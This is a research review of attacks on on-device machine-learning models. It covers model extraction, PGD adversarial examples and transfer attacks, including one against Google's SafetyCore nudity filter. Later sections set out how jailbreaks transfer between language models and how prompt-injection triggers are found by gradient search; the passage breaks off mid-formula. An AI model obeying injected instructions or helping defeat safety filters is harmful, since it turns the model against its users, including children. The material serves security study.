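The clip keeps q within the range that the format allows, such as −128 to 127 for 8 bits. Suppose w = 0.137, s = 0.02 and z = 3. Dividing 0.137 by 0.02 gives 6.85, adding 3 gives 9.85, and rounding gives 10, so the file stores 10. Decoding reverses these steps:

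w ≈ s(q − z) = 0.02 × (10 − 3) = 0.14

The decoded weight is off by 0.003. Unless the original weight was clipped, the error can't exceed half the scale, which is 0.01 here. The runtime needs s and z to interpret the integers, so the file has to contain them too. Anyone who can read the file can therefore decode all the weights almost exactly, despite the quantisation.

The rounding inside the calculation is more of an obstacle. A rounded number stays the same while its input changes slightly, then jumps to the next integer. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use the gradient to work out how to change the input. A rebuilt model needs a smooth substitute for the rounding.

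### Rebuilding the model

*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents REOM, a tool that converts a LiteRT model to ONNX, an open format for moving models between frameworks, and then to PyTorch. Tools for both steps already existed, but they rarely worked on models from real apps. The researchers searched 173,905 Google Play apps and extracted 244 LiteRT models, of which the existing tools could convert only 16.

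REOM repairs the ONNX version before the final step. Where an operation exists only to decode stored weights, REOM decodes them once, saves the result and deletes the operation. It also replaces operations designed for phones with combinations of basic ones. For example, it replaces the operation that quantises a layer's values with a division, an addition and a clip, leaving out the rounding so that gradients can pass through. These two repairs fixed every case they applied to.

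Some models also contain operations that the developer wrote or that newer software no longer supports. REOM looks for a standard operation with a similar name, runs both on 100 inputs, and substitutes the standard one if the outputs are close enough. This worked for only 6 of the 24 models with such operations. The other 18 were REOM's only failures, so it converted 226 of the 244 models (93%).

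For most of the converted models, the average output differed from the original's by less than 0.1% of the output range. Zhou's team also tested nine image classifiers that have public test pictures, and conversion changed their accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models*, describe a second tool, later published as *TIM* (2024). It decodes the weights in the same way but rebuilds the model in Keras, another training library. TIM calculates settings that conversion for the phone has stripped out from the sizes of each layer's inputs and outputs. A convolution, for instance, slides a small window across the picture, and its stride is the distance the window moves each time. If a window 3 positions wide turns a row of 224 positions into 112, TIM calculates the stride as:

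round((224 − 3)/(112 − 1)) = round(1.99) = 2

TIM also recovers the code that prepares the app's input. Without it, an attacker who has the right model may still prepare the image incorrectly. In one app that Wu's team examined, the model expected photos of 300 by 300 pixels and gave wrong results at 256 by 256. Another app stored the colour values in an unusual order. TIM starts where the app calls the runtime, traces every earlier step that affects the input, and translates those steps into Python. The median reconstruction took 17 seconds on a desktop computer.

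REOM doesn't work on models that a developer has compiled into machine code. *NeuroScope*, by Wu, Zou and colleagues, handles these models by analysing the compiled program as it runs.

### From a gradient to an altered picture

The simplest way to use the gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the whole picture in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is when the correct label is y, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every input value moves up or down by exactly ε.

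A toy detector shows why such small changes are enough. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a single number u, called the logit. It then converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Suppose a photo scores 0.20, which corresponds to a logit of −1.39, and the detector raises an alarm above 0.5. The input values run from 0 to 1, and the average absolute weight is 0.001. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes then push the logit upwards, by a total of:

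150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5

The new logit is about 0.12, and the score rises to 0.53. No colour value has changed by more than three of the 255 brightness levels. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out. With weights of similar size, the logit would typically have shifted by about 0.004, almost 400 times less.

A real network isn't linear, so the best direction changes as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

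xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and the clip keeps each value within ε of its value in the original picture. With ε = 8 and α = 1, a green value that starts at 100 might rise to 108 and stay there, or start to fall if its gradient changes sign. To get a specific wrong label, the attacker uses that label in the loss and moves in the direction that reduces the loss.

These methods suit images and sound, whose values an attacker can change slightly. Text is harder to attack this way because there is nothing halfway between two words.

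### How often the attacks succeed

Zhou and colleagues used PGD on the nine rebuilt classifiers to alter pictures, then gave those pictures to the original phone models. For comparison, they also made altered pictures with surrogates, similar public models that they fine-tuned for the same tasks. They used only pictures that the phone model had classified correctly before the change. They capped the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which limits the change to the whole picture rather than to each value.

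The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that produced any wrong label.

| Classifier | Rebuilt model, distance 0.01 | Surrogate, distance 0.01 | Rebuilt model, distance 1.0 | Surrogate, distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 89.0 | 4.6 | 99.7 | 10.2 |
| Plants | 72.3 | 2.6 | 99.9 | 41.4 |
| Cassava disease | 58.0 | 1.3 | 99.9 | 30.9 |
| Birds | 56.0 | 1.3 | 99.5 | 27.7 |
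| Insects | 41.8 | 0.6 | 96.3 | 23.9 |
| Fruit | 2.9 | 0 | 99.6 | 4.0 |
| Skin cancer | 1.9 | 0 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Plant disease | 0.8 | 0 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Sign language | 0.6 | 0 | 100 | 12.4 |

The paper's headline result is that REOM raises the success rate on the ImageNet classifier from 10.23% to 89.03% with a change a hundred times smaller. This compares the surrogate at distance 1.0 with the rebuilt model at 0.01. In the same comparison, the rebuilt model did better for five of the nine classifiers and the surrogate for the other four. When both methods had the same limit, the rebuilt model did better every time, usually by a wide margin. At distance 1.0, it also produced a wrong label chosen by the attacker in 72% to nearly 100% of attempts, while the surrogates never exceeded 11%.

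Wu and colleagues tested more models, but less thoroughly. They found 800 distinct models in about 15,000 apps from five app stores and ran PGD on 100 of the models. With 10 steps, 56 models failed at a limit of 8 and 78 failed at a limit of 16. They used only 20 pictures per model and counted a classifier as vulnerable if at least 60% of its answers changed, so one that got half of the altered pictures wrong would have passed. More than half of the 100 models restyle photos, for example as paintings. An attack on one of those may produce an ugly picture but is unlikely to cause much harm. Only 11 models were classifiers and another 11 detected objects, so the overall failure rate of 56% is weak evidence about apps where a wrong answer would matter.

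The team also used gradients to design a printable pattern of dotted lines to stop one app from recognising a receipt while leaving the text readable. The app's confidence score for "receipt" fell from 0.99 to 0.10. A random pattern of lines left it at 0.99, which suggests that the specific design caused the failure.

### The attack on Google's nudity detector

In September 2025 Guyomard and colleagues used these methods against the image classifier they had extracted from SafetyCore. They rebuilt the classifier with REOM. The rebuilt model's outputs did not differ significantly from those of the quantised original, so they saw no need to simulate the rounding.

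To calculate a useful gradient, the researchers needed a loss, which meant working out what the model had learned to do. It took an image of 224 by 224 pixels and had connections typical of ResNet, a common family of image classifiers. It returned four numbers, each of which had passed through a sigmoid, the function that the toy detector uses to turn a logit into a score. A model that chooses one category usually ends with a softmax, which makes the scores add up to 1. Separate sigmoids suggest separate yes-or-no labels. Explicit pictures pushed some of the four scores above 0.5, while harmless ones kept them all below it. The researchers concluded that Google had probably trained the model with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for this kind of task:

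L = −Σₖ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

Here pₖ is the score for label k, and yₖ is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. In a harmless photo, every yₖ is 0. If an attacker changes the photo to increase L, the scores rise until the detector reports nudity. To hide an explicit photo, the attacker can keep every yₖ at 0 and change the photo to reduce L, which lowers the scores.

Guyomard's team demonstrated only the first direction and chose not to illustrate the other for ethical reasons. They altered three harmless pictures with PGD and sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred all three and warned of possible nudity. They give no success rate for either direction.

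The paper nevertheless concludes that an attacker could bypass the filter completely, whatever the picture. A bypass is very plausible because it uses the same model and the same gradients, but it may be harder than causing a false alarm. If one high score is enough to blur a picture, the attacker has to bring all four scores below the threshold. An explicit photo may also start with a very high score. In the toy example, a photo that scored 0.99 would need a change of about 8 brightness levels to fall below 0.5, roughly three times as much as the harmless photo needed. That change would still be hard to see. However, three false alarms don't establish that the bypass works on every picture. The test pictures were also the size that the model expects, and the researchers saved them without compression because JPEG would have removed part of the alteration.

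All three authors work for Skyld, which sells protection against model theft and adversarial examples, according to the product directory CyberSecTools. One of them, Marie Paindavoine, founded it. They have a commercial interest in showing that unprotected models are dangerous, but they name the exact version of SafetyCore they tested, so others can check the result.

The immediate harm from a bypass is limited because the filter only gives a warning. A user can still view or send a blurred picture, according to Engadget's *Google Messages starts rolling out sensitive content warnings for nude images*. The warnings are on by default for supervised children and signed-in teenagers, and off for adults. A bypass would mainly expose a young person to a picture without warning, or remove a prompt that might have stopped them from sending one.

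Google does not appear to have responded to the paper publicly or announced a fix. It has since expanded SafetyCore's role, and Google Messages began checking videos in October 2025, according to BGR's *Google Messages Just Upgraded Its Safety Feature That Detects Explicit Content* (2025). Android Authority's *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (2026) reports unfinished code that would add the check to Android's photo picker, which many apps use. IlSoftware.it's *Android introduce la scansione locale delle immagini* describes a planned interface that would let any app use the phone to classify a picture. One possible result is that the content is blocked, so fooling the detector could eventually do more than add or remove a warning.

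An update to the model might stop existing adversarial pictures from working. But if Google ships the new model in the same readable form, an attacker can extract it and repeat the process.

### Inputs that fool only the compressed model

An attacker who extracts a model from a phone gets the compressed version, while the developer may be testing a different version. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Tale of Two Models* that a company may ship thousands of compressed versions of one model to suit different chips. Engineers therefore tend to use the full-precision original when they check a model or investigate an error.

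Quantising a model changes more of its predictions than the drop in accuracy shows. Quantising ResNet50 to 8 bits reduced its accuracy from 72.1% to 70.1%, but on 8.1% of the test photos, one version was right and the other wrong. For two other networks, the shares were 6.3% and 7.9%.

Hao's team designed an attack called DIVA to find pictures on which the two versions disagree. It uses PGD but replaces the usual loss with:

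L = p_original(y) − c · p_compressed(y)

Each p is the probability that one version assigns to the correct label y. Increasing L keeps the original's probability high while pushing the compressed version's down. The constant c, normally 1, sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the compressed version. In one example, the compressed model identified an altered image of a pineapple as a cairn (a pile of stones) with 79% confidence, while the original still recognised a pineapple with 76% confidence.

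The researchers tested DIVA on 3,000 ImageNet photos for each of three networks, with ε = 8 and up to 20 steps. They counted an attack as successful only if the compressed model was wrong and the original was still right. DIVA succeeded on 92% to 97% of the photos, compared with 30% to 51% for ordinary PGD. PGD fooled the compressed model slightly more often, by at most 3.6 percentage points, but it usually fooled the original too.

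Those results depend on the attacker having both versions, which is unlikely if the original never leaves the company's servers. Hao and colleagues therefore also tried the attack with only the compressed model. They trained a full-precision surrogate to imitate it and used that in place of the original. The success rate fell to between 71% and 96%. They also tested a face recogniser, this time with access to both versions, and ran the compressed one in LiteRT on a phone-type processor. DIVA succeeded on 98% of the faces, in one case making the compressed model mistake Nicolas Cage for Jerry Seinfeld.

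Testing only the original model can't reveal these failures, because the attack selects pictures that the original gets right. Suppose a user reports that a camera misidentified someone, and an engineer runs the saved picture through the original model on the company's server. The model gives the correct name, so the engineer may blame a faulty camera or dismiss the report. To reproduce the error, the engineer would need the version running on that device.

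A company could instead run both versions on a picture and flag any disagreement, but with these networks it would also flag 6% to 8% of ordinary photos. The gap in confidence is a better signal. The two versions' confidence in the correct label differed by an average of about 8 percentage points on unaltered photos, and DIVA increased the gap to between 57 and 72 points. An attacker who knew about this check could aim for a smaller gap, but Hao and colleagues did not test how well DIVA would work then.

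## What can attackers do with a related model?

An attacker who can rebuild an extracted model in training software usually does best by attacking it directly. This may be impossible if the developer has encrypted the model, compiled it into machine code or kept it on a server. The attacker can then look for a related model, such as the public model that the developer fine-tuned, the Android version of an iPhone model, or the compressed phone version of a server model. They compute an adversarial example on the related model and hope that it transfers to the target.

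Attackers can use a public model in this way to attack the apps built on it, and they can use a model on a phone to attack a larger one that never leaves the company's servers.

### Why relatives share weaknesses

A model learns any pattern in its training data that helps it predict, including faint textures that people don't notice. An attacker can erase or imitate these faint patterns with very small changes to the input. Models trained on similar data tend to rely on the same fragile patterns, and models with similar architectures tend to process them in similar ways. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) lists both similarities among the reasons attacks transfer from one model to another. A fine-tuned model is linked even more directly to the pre-trained model it came from, because it keeps many of the same weights.

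The toy detector described earlier gives an idea of how close the relationship has to be. Suppose the attacker has only a surrogate, which gives the right direction of change for a share p of the 150,528 input values. Changes in the right direction raise the target's logit, and the rest lower it. If the weights have similar sizes, the total is:

shift = (2p − 1) × shift from a direct attack

With p = 0.5, the surrogate is no better than guessing, and the changes cancel out. With p = 0.75, the attacker gets half the effect of a direct attack. The harmless photo that needed a change of about 2.4 brightness levels to set off the alarm now needs about 4.7, which most people still wouldn't notice. So a surrogate can be wrong on a quarter of the input values and still be useful. A real network's gradient changes as the picture changes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

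### From a public model to the apps built on it

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, searched 62,822 Android apps and extracted 267 LiteRT models, of which 182 came unchanged from Google's Mobile Vision framework. They compared the other 85 with the public models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's model library, using this measure:

structural similarity = 2 × matching layers / total layers in both models

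Layers match if they have the same type, shape and data format and appear in the same order. By this measure, 43 of the 85 models (51%) were more than 80% similar to a public one. The paper's introduction gives 61%, which is inconsistent with that count.

The researchers then picked ten apps with models fine-tuned from MobileNet. They ran 11 attack methods on each model's public ancestor and gave the altered pictures, ten per app, to the app's own model. Each app misread at least one picture under at least one method, and on that basis the researchers report that all ten were successfully attacked. The average success rate was 23%, compared with 7% when they used a randomly chosen public model instead of the ancestor. A model that judges whether fruit has gone bad completely withstood nine of the 11 methods.

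Attacks succeeded more often on models whose developers had left more of the weights unchanged, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten models. The most vulnerable model was a skin cancer classifier that was 98% similar to its ancestor, and attacks on it had an average success rate of 57%. However, attacks using random public models also fooled it on three pictures out of ten with almost every method. The same three pictures may have been easy to misread, or the classifier may have got them wrong before any attack, so the 57% average may overstate the attack's effect.

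Attacking the ancestor has an obvious weakness because the ancestor was trained for a different task. The public MobileNet recognises everyday objects, so its gradient may be little help in making an app mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) addresses this by fine-tuning the ancestor before attacking it. An attacker without the developer's training data would struggle to copy the whole app model. But to make the app miss stop signs, they only need a model that separates stop signs from something else, which Huang and Chen call a binary adversarial model.

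To build a binary surrogate, the attacker compares the app's model with its ancestor to see which layers the developer retrained. They collect pictures of stop signs and of another class, and keep those that the app classifies correctly. They then retrain the same layers of the ancestor to detect whether a picture shows a stop sign, and use the resulting model's gradients to alter pictures of stop signs. The attack works better if the second class is the one that the app most often confuses with stop signs, because the pictures then need less alteration to be mistaken for that class.

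The table gives the percentage of pictures that fooled the target in Huang and Chen's laboratory tests.

| Task and ancestor | Ancestor alone | Binary surrogate | Binary surrogate, most confusable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, MobileNetV2 | 34 | 72 | 78 |
| Flowers, MobileNetV2 | 14 | 36 | 44 |
| Flowers, InceptionV3 | 4 | 12 | 22 |
| Flowers, ResNet50V2 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Everyday objects, MobileNetV2 | 6 | 14 | 24 |

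Each result comes from only 50 pictures of one class, so small differences mean little. When the researchers repeated the MobileNetV2 flower test for another comparison, the ancestor alone scored 22% instead of 14%. The binary surrogate's advantage is too large to be explained by that much noise.

Retraining more of the model did not help the developer defend it. Attacks made with the binary surrogate fooled the model on 36% of pictures when the developer had retrained only the final layer, and on 50% to 58% when 10 to 60 more layers had been retrained. The attacker can see which layers changed and retrain the same ones.

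Huang and Chen found 53 real apps that used fine-tuned public models and successfully attacked 38 of them (72%). Some of the others had no readable list of labels, so the researchers couldn't choose a class to attack. For rare tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer, they couldn't find enough pictures to train the surrogate. The share of pictures that worked varied by app. It was 94% for melanoma in a skin cancer app, 76% for stop signs in a driving app, and 56% for 500-rupee notes in an app that reads out banknotes to blind users.

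Both studies predate REOM, a tool that lets attackers compute gradients for most readable LiteRT files. The binary surrogate also requires a readable file, because the attacker must compare the model's layers with its ancestor's. The surrogate is now mainly useful for the few readable models that the conversion tools can't handle.

### When the attacker can't read the target

An attacker who can't read a model can still run it inside the app and train a surrogate on its outputs. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes two attacks of this kind on Android. Deng and colleagues built a training set from the app's behaviour, which indicates what its model recognises. Cao and colleagues modified the running app to record each input with the model's output, then trained a surrogate on those pairs.

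An attacker may be able to attack an iPhone app's model by using the model in the Android version of the app. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) assumed that attackers could not get the weights of Core ML models. For ten such models, they found the Android counterpart, rebuilt it in PyTorch and attacked it with ten methods. On average, 72% of the altered pictures fooled the Android model and 70% fooled the iPhone model. The paper's introduction gives 75% for iPhones, which is higher than its results table supports. Attacks made on the public model from which the app's model was derived averaged 34%, though the researchers could find such a public model for only eight of the ten.

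Converting a model from one format to the other therefore gave almost no protection. Even a version difference barely mattered in one bird identification app, which used version 18 of its model on iPhones and version 17 on Android. The success rates were 76% and 78%. The method's main limit is that it needs an Android counterpart. Hu and colleagues found one for only 18% of the 1,883 models in the iPhone apps they studied, though these models often performed the app's central function.

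### From open foundation models to their descendants

Recent work has moved from MobileNet to foundation models, which are much larger pre-trained models. Examples include CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and SAM, which outlines the objects in a picture. Developers often keep the encoder, the part that turns a picture into a list of numbers summarising its content, and add new output layers. An attacker who has downloaded the encoder can look for the small change that distorts this summary most:

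maximise d(E(x + δ), E(x)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here E is the encoder and d measures the distance between two summaries. The attacker doesn't need to know what the descendant does, because any output layers will receive a misleading summary.

In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), Silva, Becattini and Seidenari attacked CLIP and similar models this way and reported that the altered pictures disrupted classification, captioning, image search, segmentation and depth estimation. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) extends the threat to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and often use CLIP as their encoder. But a distorted summary doesn't always produce a wrong answer. According to *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, researchers had "barely verified" that earlier attacks on SAM's encoder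 carried over to models built on it.

It is also harder to make a model give a particular wrong answer than to cause any error. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the descendant gives the label the attacker chose, a condition that earlier attacks on public encoders did not have to meet. The defender does have one advantage, which is that the developer can change the encoder during fine-tuning, while the attacker has to work from the released version. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) tries to exploit this.

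The same question arises for language models, especially on phones, where several features may share one base model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested it with jailbreaks, prompts that make a model comply with requests it was safety-trained to refuse. They fine-tuned each of eight open-weight chat models on five public datasets for following instructions, coding and mathematics. Jailbreaks transferred better to a fine-tuned model when they were made on the model it was fine-tuned from than when they were made on an unrelated model. Of the jailbreaks found by a standard gradient-guided search on the original model, 9% to 40% also worked on its fine-tuned versions, depending on the original model.

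Tan's team then designed a stronger attack. They fine-tuned their own copies of the ancestor on tasks other than the target's and recorded which jailbreaks still worked. They used these results to train a simple classifier that predicts from the ancestor's internal activations whether a jailbreak will still work after fine-tuning. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right about 75% of the time on a descendant it had not been trained on. The team then searched for prompts that the classifier rated highly, which raised the success rate to between 63% and 89%.

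That beat the standard search for all eight models, even when that search had full access to the target. AutoDAN, another established method, did better on four of the eight when it also had full access. An attack designed for image encoders, which the researchers adapted to text, succeeded only 2% to 11% of the time, so methods for images may not carry over to language. All the figures come from models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, and a commercial product may also have filters around the model.

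### From the phone to the server

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the risk that a company's on-device model poses to its larger model. They imagine a company that checks uploads for nudity with a classifier on its servers and puts a smaller version on phones. A person who wants to get a picture past the server can first study the phone version to work out how to alter it. They upload the altered picture themselves, so they don't need to get it into anyone else's app.

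The researchers describe the problem as two games. In Game A, the defender trains a server model and lets the attacker send it queries. The attacker takes an ordinary picture and tries to alter it so that the server gets it wrong. In Game B, the defender also makes an on-device version and gives the attacker a copy. The attacker can do anything with the copy but still has to fool the server, and only queries to the server count as a cost. Publishing the phone model does this much harm:

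vulnerability increase = Pr[attacker wins Game B] − Pr[attacker wins Game A]

The defender only has to avoid making the server model easier to fool than it already was. This doesn't require making the model robust, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

To measure transfer, Hong's team defined the relative fooling rate:

relative fooling rate = (A − A_device) / (A − A_server)

A is the server model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. A_device and A_server are its accuracy on pictures altered with the phone model and with the server model itself. Suppose A, A_device and A_server are 91%, 46% and 1%. Pictures altered with the phone model then lower accuracy by 45 points, and those altered with the server model lower it by 90, so the rate is 45/90, or 0.5. A rate of 1 means the phone model is as useful to the attacker as the server model.

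### How a surrogate saves queries

If transfer fails, the attacker can use the server's answers to correct the surrogate's mistakes. Without a surrogate, they have to estimate the gradient by trial and error. They shift the picture by a small amount σ in a random direction u and see how much the loss changes. After q trials, the estimate is:

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [(L(x + σuᵢ, y) − L(x, y)) / σ] uᵢ

A picture has thousands of values, so a random direction almost always has very little in common with the gradient, and each query reveals very little. Hong's team used P-RGF, a method by Cheng and colleagues, which tilts the random directions towards the surrogate's gradient v:

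uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · ξᵢ

Here ξᵢ is a random direction at right angles to v, and both have length 1. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker trusts the surrogate. A few queries are enough to confirm an accurate v, and if v is poor, the random part still allows slow progress.

Hong and colleagues tested 19 pairs of server and phone models, covering six ways of making the phone model and two image datasets. They altered 1,000 images at ε = 8 and allowed up to 4,000 queries per image. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with a ResNet50 as the server model. Its columns are the relative fooling rate for PGD, then the average number of queries and the success rate for P-RGF.

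| Surrogate | Relative fooling rate | Queries | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,050 | 28 |
| Quantised server model | 1.00 | 14 | 100 |
| Pruned server model | 1.00 | 15 | 100 |
| ResNet18 distilled from the server model | 0.70 | 750 | 85 |
| NASNet distilled from the server model | 0.40 | 1,710 | 62 |
| MobileNetV2 trained separately | 0.72 | 660 | 87 |
| SqueezeNet trained separately | 0.45 | 1,510 | 67 |
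| The attacker's own ResNet50 | 0.66 | 860 | 82 |

The paper's headline saving of 10 to 100 times doesn't hold for all of these pairs. The quantised model cut the number of queries by a factor of more than 200, while the distilled NASNet cut it by less than half. The averages also appear to count each failure as 4,000 queries, so they partly duplicate the success rate.

The last row is a useful baseline because an attacker might train a surrogate even if the company published nothing. The distilled NASNet and the SqueezeNet helped less than the attacker's own ResNet50, so publishing them would have added little risk in this test. However, the test assumed that the attacker had the company's training data and knew its model's architecture. A real attacker would probably have neither, so the published model might be more useful to them than the table suggests.

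The results on larger ImageNet photos were similar. A quantised ResNet50 gave a relative fooling rate of 1.00 and needed 12 queries, while a separately trained MobileNetV2 gave 0.35. The researchers also tested once-for-all networks, from which a company can cut smaller models without retraining. Attacks using six of these smaller models transferred at rates of 0.95 to 1.00.

Hong's team also tried the attack on two commercial services that produce a server model and an edge model from a customer's data. Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced two models that differed only in quantisation, and the attacks succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. The attack mostly failed on Google's AutoML, where P-RGF fooled the server model 20% of the time with the edge model as a surrogate, compared with 23% without a surrogate.

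The AutoML edge model was a LiteRT file, so the researchers could only approximate its gradients. Tools such as REOM would now give an attacker better gradients. The researchers also attribute the poor results partly to the service accepting only whole-number colour values, which rounds away small changes. Rounding would certainly hurt P-RGF, whose test changes are tiny. It explains the weak transfer results less well, because PGD could change each value by up to eight whole levels. The two AutoML models may simply have been less similar to each other than Amazon's were.

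### Why faithful compression raises the risk

Quantisation is supposed to change a model's behaviour as little as possible, so it also tends to preserve the gradients that an attacker needs. Hong and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients for the same picture:

similarity = (g_server · g_device) / (‖g_server‖ ‖g_device‖)

The value is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It predicted attack success better than comparing the models' outputs or internal activations did. Quantised and pruned models had the highest similarity, and models trained from scratch had the lowest.

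The risk comes more from compressed models inheriting the server model's weights than from their high accuracy. The separately trained MobileNetV2 was as accurate as the server model, at about 92% against 91%, yet it was much less useful to an attacker than the quantised model. Companies have good reasons to reuse the server model's weights, because training a second model costs more and often gives a less accurate result.

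Further training does little to stop attacks from transferring between the two models. Hong's team fine-tuned a copy of the server model for up to 200 passes through the training data. The relative fooling rate for FGSM, a weaker one-step attack, fell from 0.82 to 0.54, but the rate for PGD stayed near 1. P-RGF still succeeded, though it needed 70 queries instead of 20.

### Can the vendor make the two models less alike?

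Hong's team proposed a remedy called similarity-unpairing, which fine-tunes the phone model to keep its accuracy while pushing its gradients away from the server model's. Its most effective version minimises:

classification loss + λ × gradient similarity

Here λ sets how strongly the training pushes the gradients apart, and is unrelated to the λ in P-RGF. According to the abstract, the defence reduces transfer by up to 90% and changes the number of queries by a factor of 10 to 100. The introduction gives 50% to 80% and a factor of 2 to 10. The results tables show a much wider range, including cases where the defence made things worse.

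| Phone model | Relative fooling rate, PGD | Queries | Success of P-RGF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 → 0.09 | 29 → 3,410 | 100 → 15 |
| Quantised ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 → 0.31 | 14 → 1,130 | 100 → 74 |
| Pruned ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 → 0.46 | 20 → 880 | 100 → 81 |
| Distilled ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 → 0.37 | 750 → 2,340 | 85 → 43 |
| Distilled NASNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.40 → 0.41 | 1,710 → 1,110 | 62 → 78 |
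| Quantised ResNet50, ImageNet | 1.00 → 0.91 | 13 → 240 | 100 → 97 |
| Pruned ResNet50, ImageNet | 1.00 → 0.94 | 12 → 150 | 100 → 99 |

The 90% reduction comes from the first row, which uses a full-size model and so defeats the purpose of making a smaller one for phones. The defence barely reduced transfer in the ImageNet rows, which are closer to a real product. It did force the attacker to send 12 to 18 times as many queries, which could help a server that watches for near-identical uploads. The quantised ImageNet model also lost three percentage points of accuracy.

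The defence was hard to tune. On the full-size model, the relative fooling rate for PGD stayed at 1.00 with λ = 0.1 but fell to 0.09 with λ = 1. With λ = 10, it rose again to 0.86, and accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. The researchers think that longer training or a higher learning rate might improve the ImageNet results.

Hong's team also leaves open whether an attacker who knows about the defence could get around it. The attacker could try training the defended model on the server's answers until the two become similar again. Updates may create another weakness, because a company that ships several versions of a phone model gives the attacker several related models to combine. Hong's team did not test how much combining them would help.

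### Does the pattern hold for language models?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, also found a link between similarity and transfer in 20 open-weight language models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. Two models counted as similar if they shared many of these neighbours. The researchers then tried 33 jailbreaking strategies on 313 harmful requests.

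For very similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to its success on the other. Less similar pairs varied, and some still shared many jailbreaks. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which are larger than those on most phones. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that jailbreaks also transfer more easily when the request only weakly activates a model's tendency to refuse.

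An attacker can also make an unrelated model more similar to the target. Angell and colleagues trained models from one family on another family's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The trained models became more like the models they imitated, and jailbreaks made on them worked better on those models. The attacker didn't have to send the target any harmful requests during training, so a filter for such requests would have nothing to block. Keeping a phone model unlike the server model may therefore not be enough to protect a server that answers ordinary questions.

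There is less evidence on attacks from small models to larger relatives. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) used altered pictures to make vision-language models keep generating text, which wastes computing power. Pictures altered using the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL led the 32-billion version to write an average of 357 tokens, well short of the 1,024-token limit. *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024) tested the opposite direction, using BERT-base, an older language model, to attack relatives of different sizes by replacing words in film reviews. The success rate varied widely, and the smallest model lost the most accuracy.

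None of these experiments repeats Hong's test with a phone model and a server model from the same vendor. The hundredfold reduction came from compressed copies that kept the server model's weights. A 3-billion-parameter phone model that a company trains separately from its cloud model may help the attacker much less, as MobileNetV2 did in Hong's table.

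## How are language models on phones attacked?

The two main attacks on language models are jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its rules, and indirect prompt injections, in which a third party targets the user by putting instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads.

In a jailbreak, the attacker requests something forbidden, which a safety-trained model or a filter may recognise. An injected instruction can look innocent. "Add this number to my contacts" is a reasonable request from the phone's owner but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics doesn't stop it from following such instructions.

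For most phone owners, prompt injection is a more serious threat than jailbreaking. A person who jailbreaks the model on their own phone gets little that they couldn't get from a downloaded model without safety training.

### Why a model obeys text it was only meant to read

An app that summarises web pages usually has a prompt template, a fixed instruction with a gap for the page. The app fills the gap and sends the model the result as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024), injection works because the model has no built-in way to tell instructions from material to work on. It has to infer the difference from wording and context, and whoever wrote the page controls some of that context.

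Pasquini's team divides the attacker's text into two parts. The payload is the instruction the attacker wants the model to carry out. The execution trigger is the text around it that makes the model treat the payload as an instruction. People used to write triggers by hand, typically as variations on telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, but the team's method, Neural Exec, finds them automatically.

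### Searching for a trigger with gradients

An attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel, but the gradient still indicates which replacement tokens are worth trying.

The attacker first gives the model the payload alone and records its answer, r. They then look for a trigger that makes the model give the same answer when the payload is buried in somebody else's prompt. The search maximises the average, over many prompts and payloads, of:

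Σⱼ (n − j)² · log P(rⱼ | c, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁)

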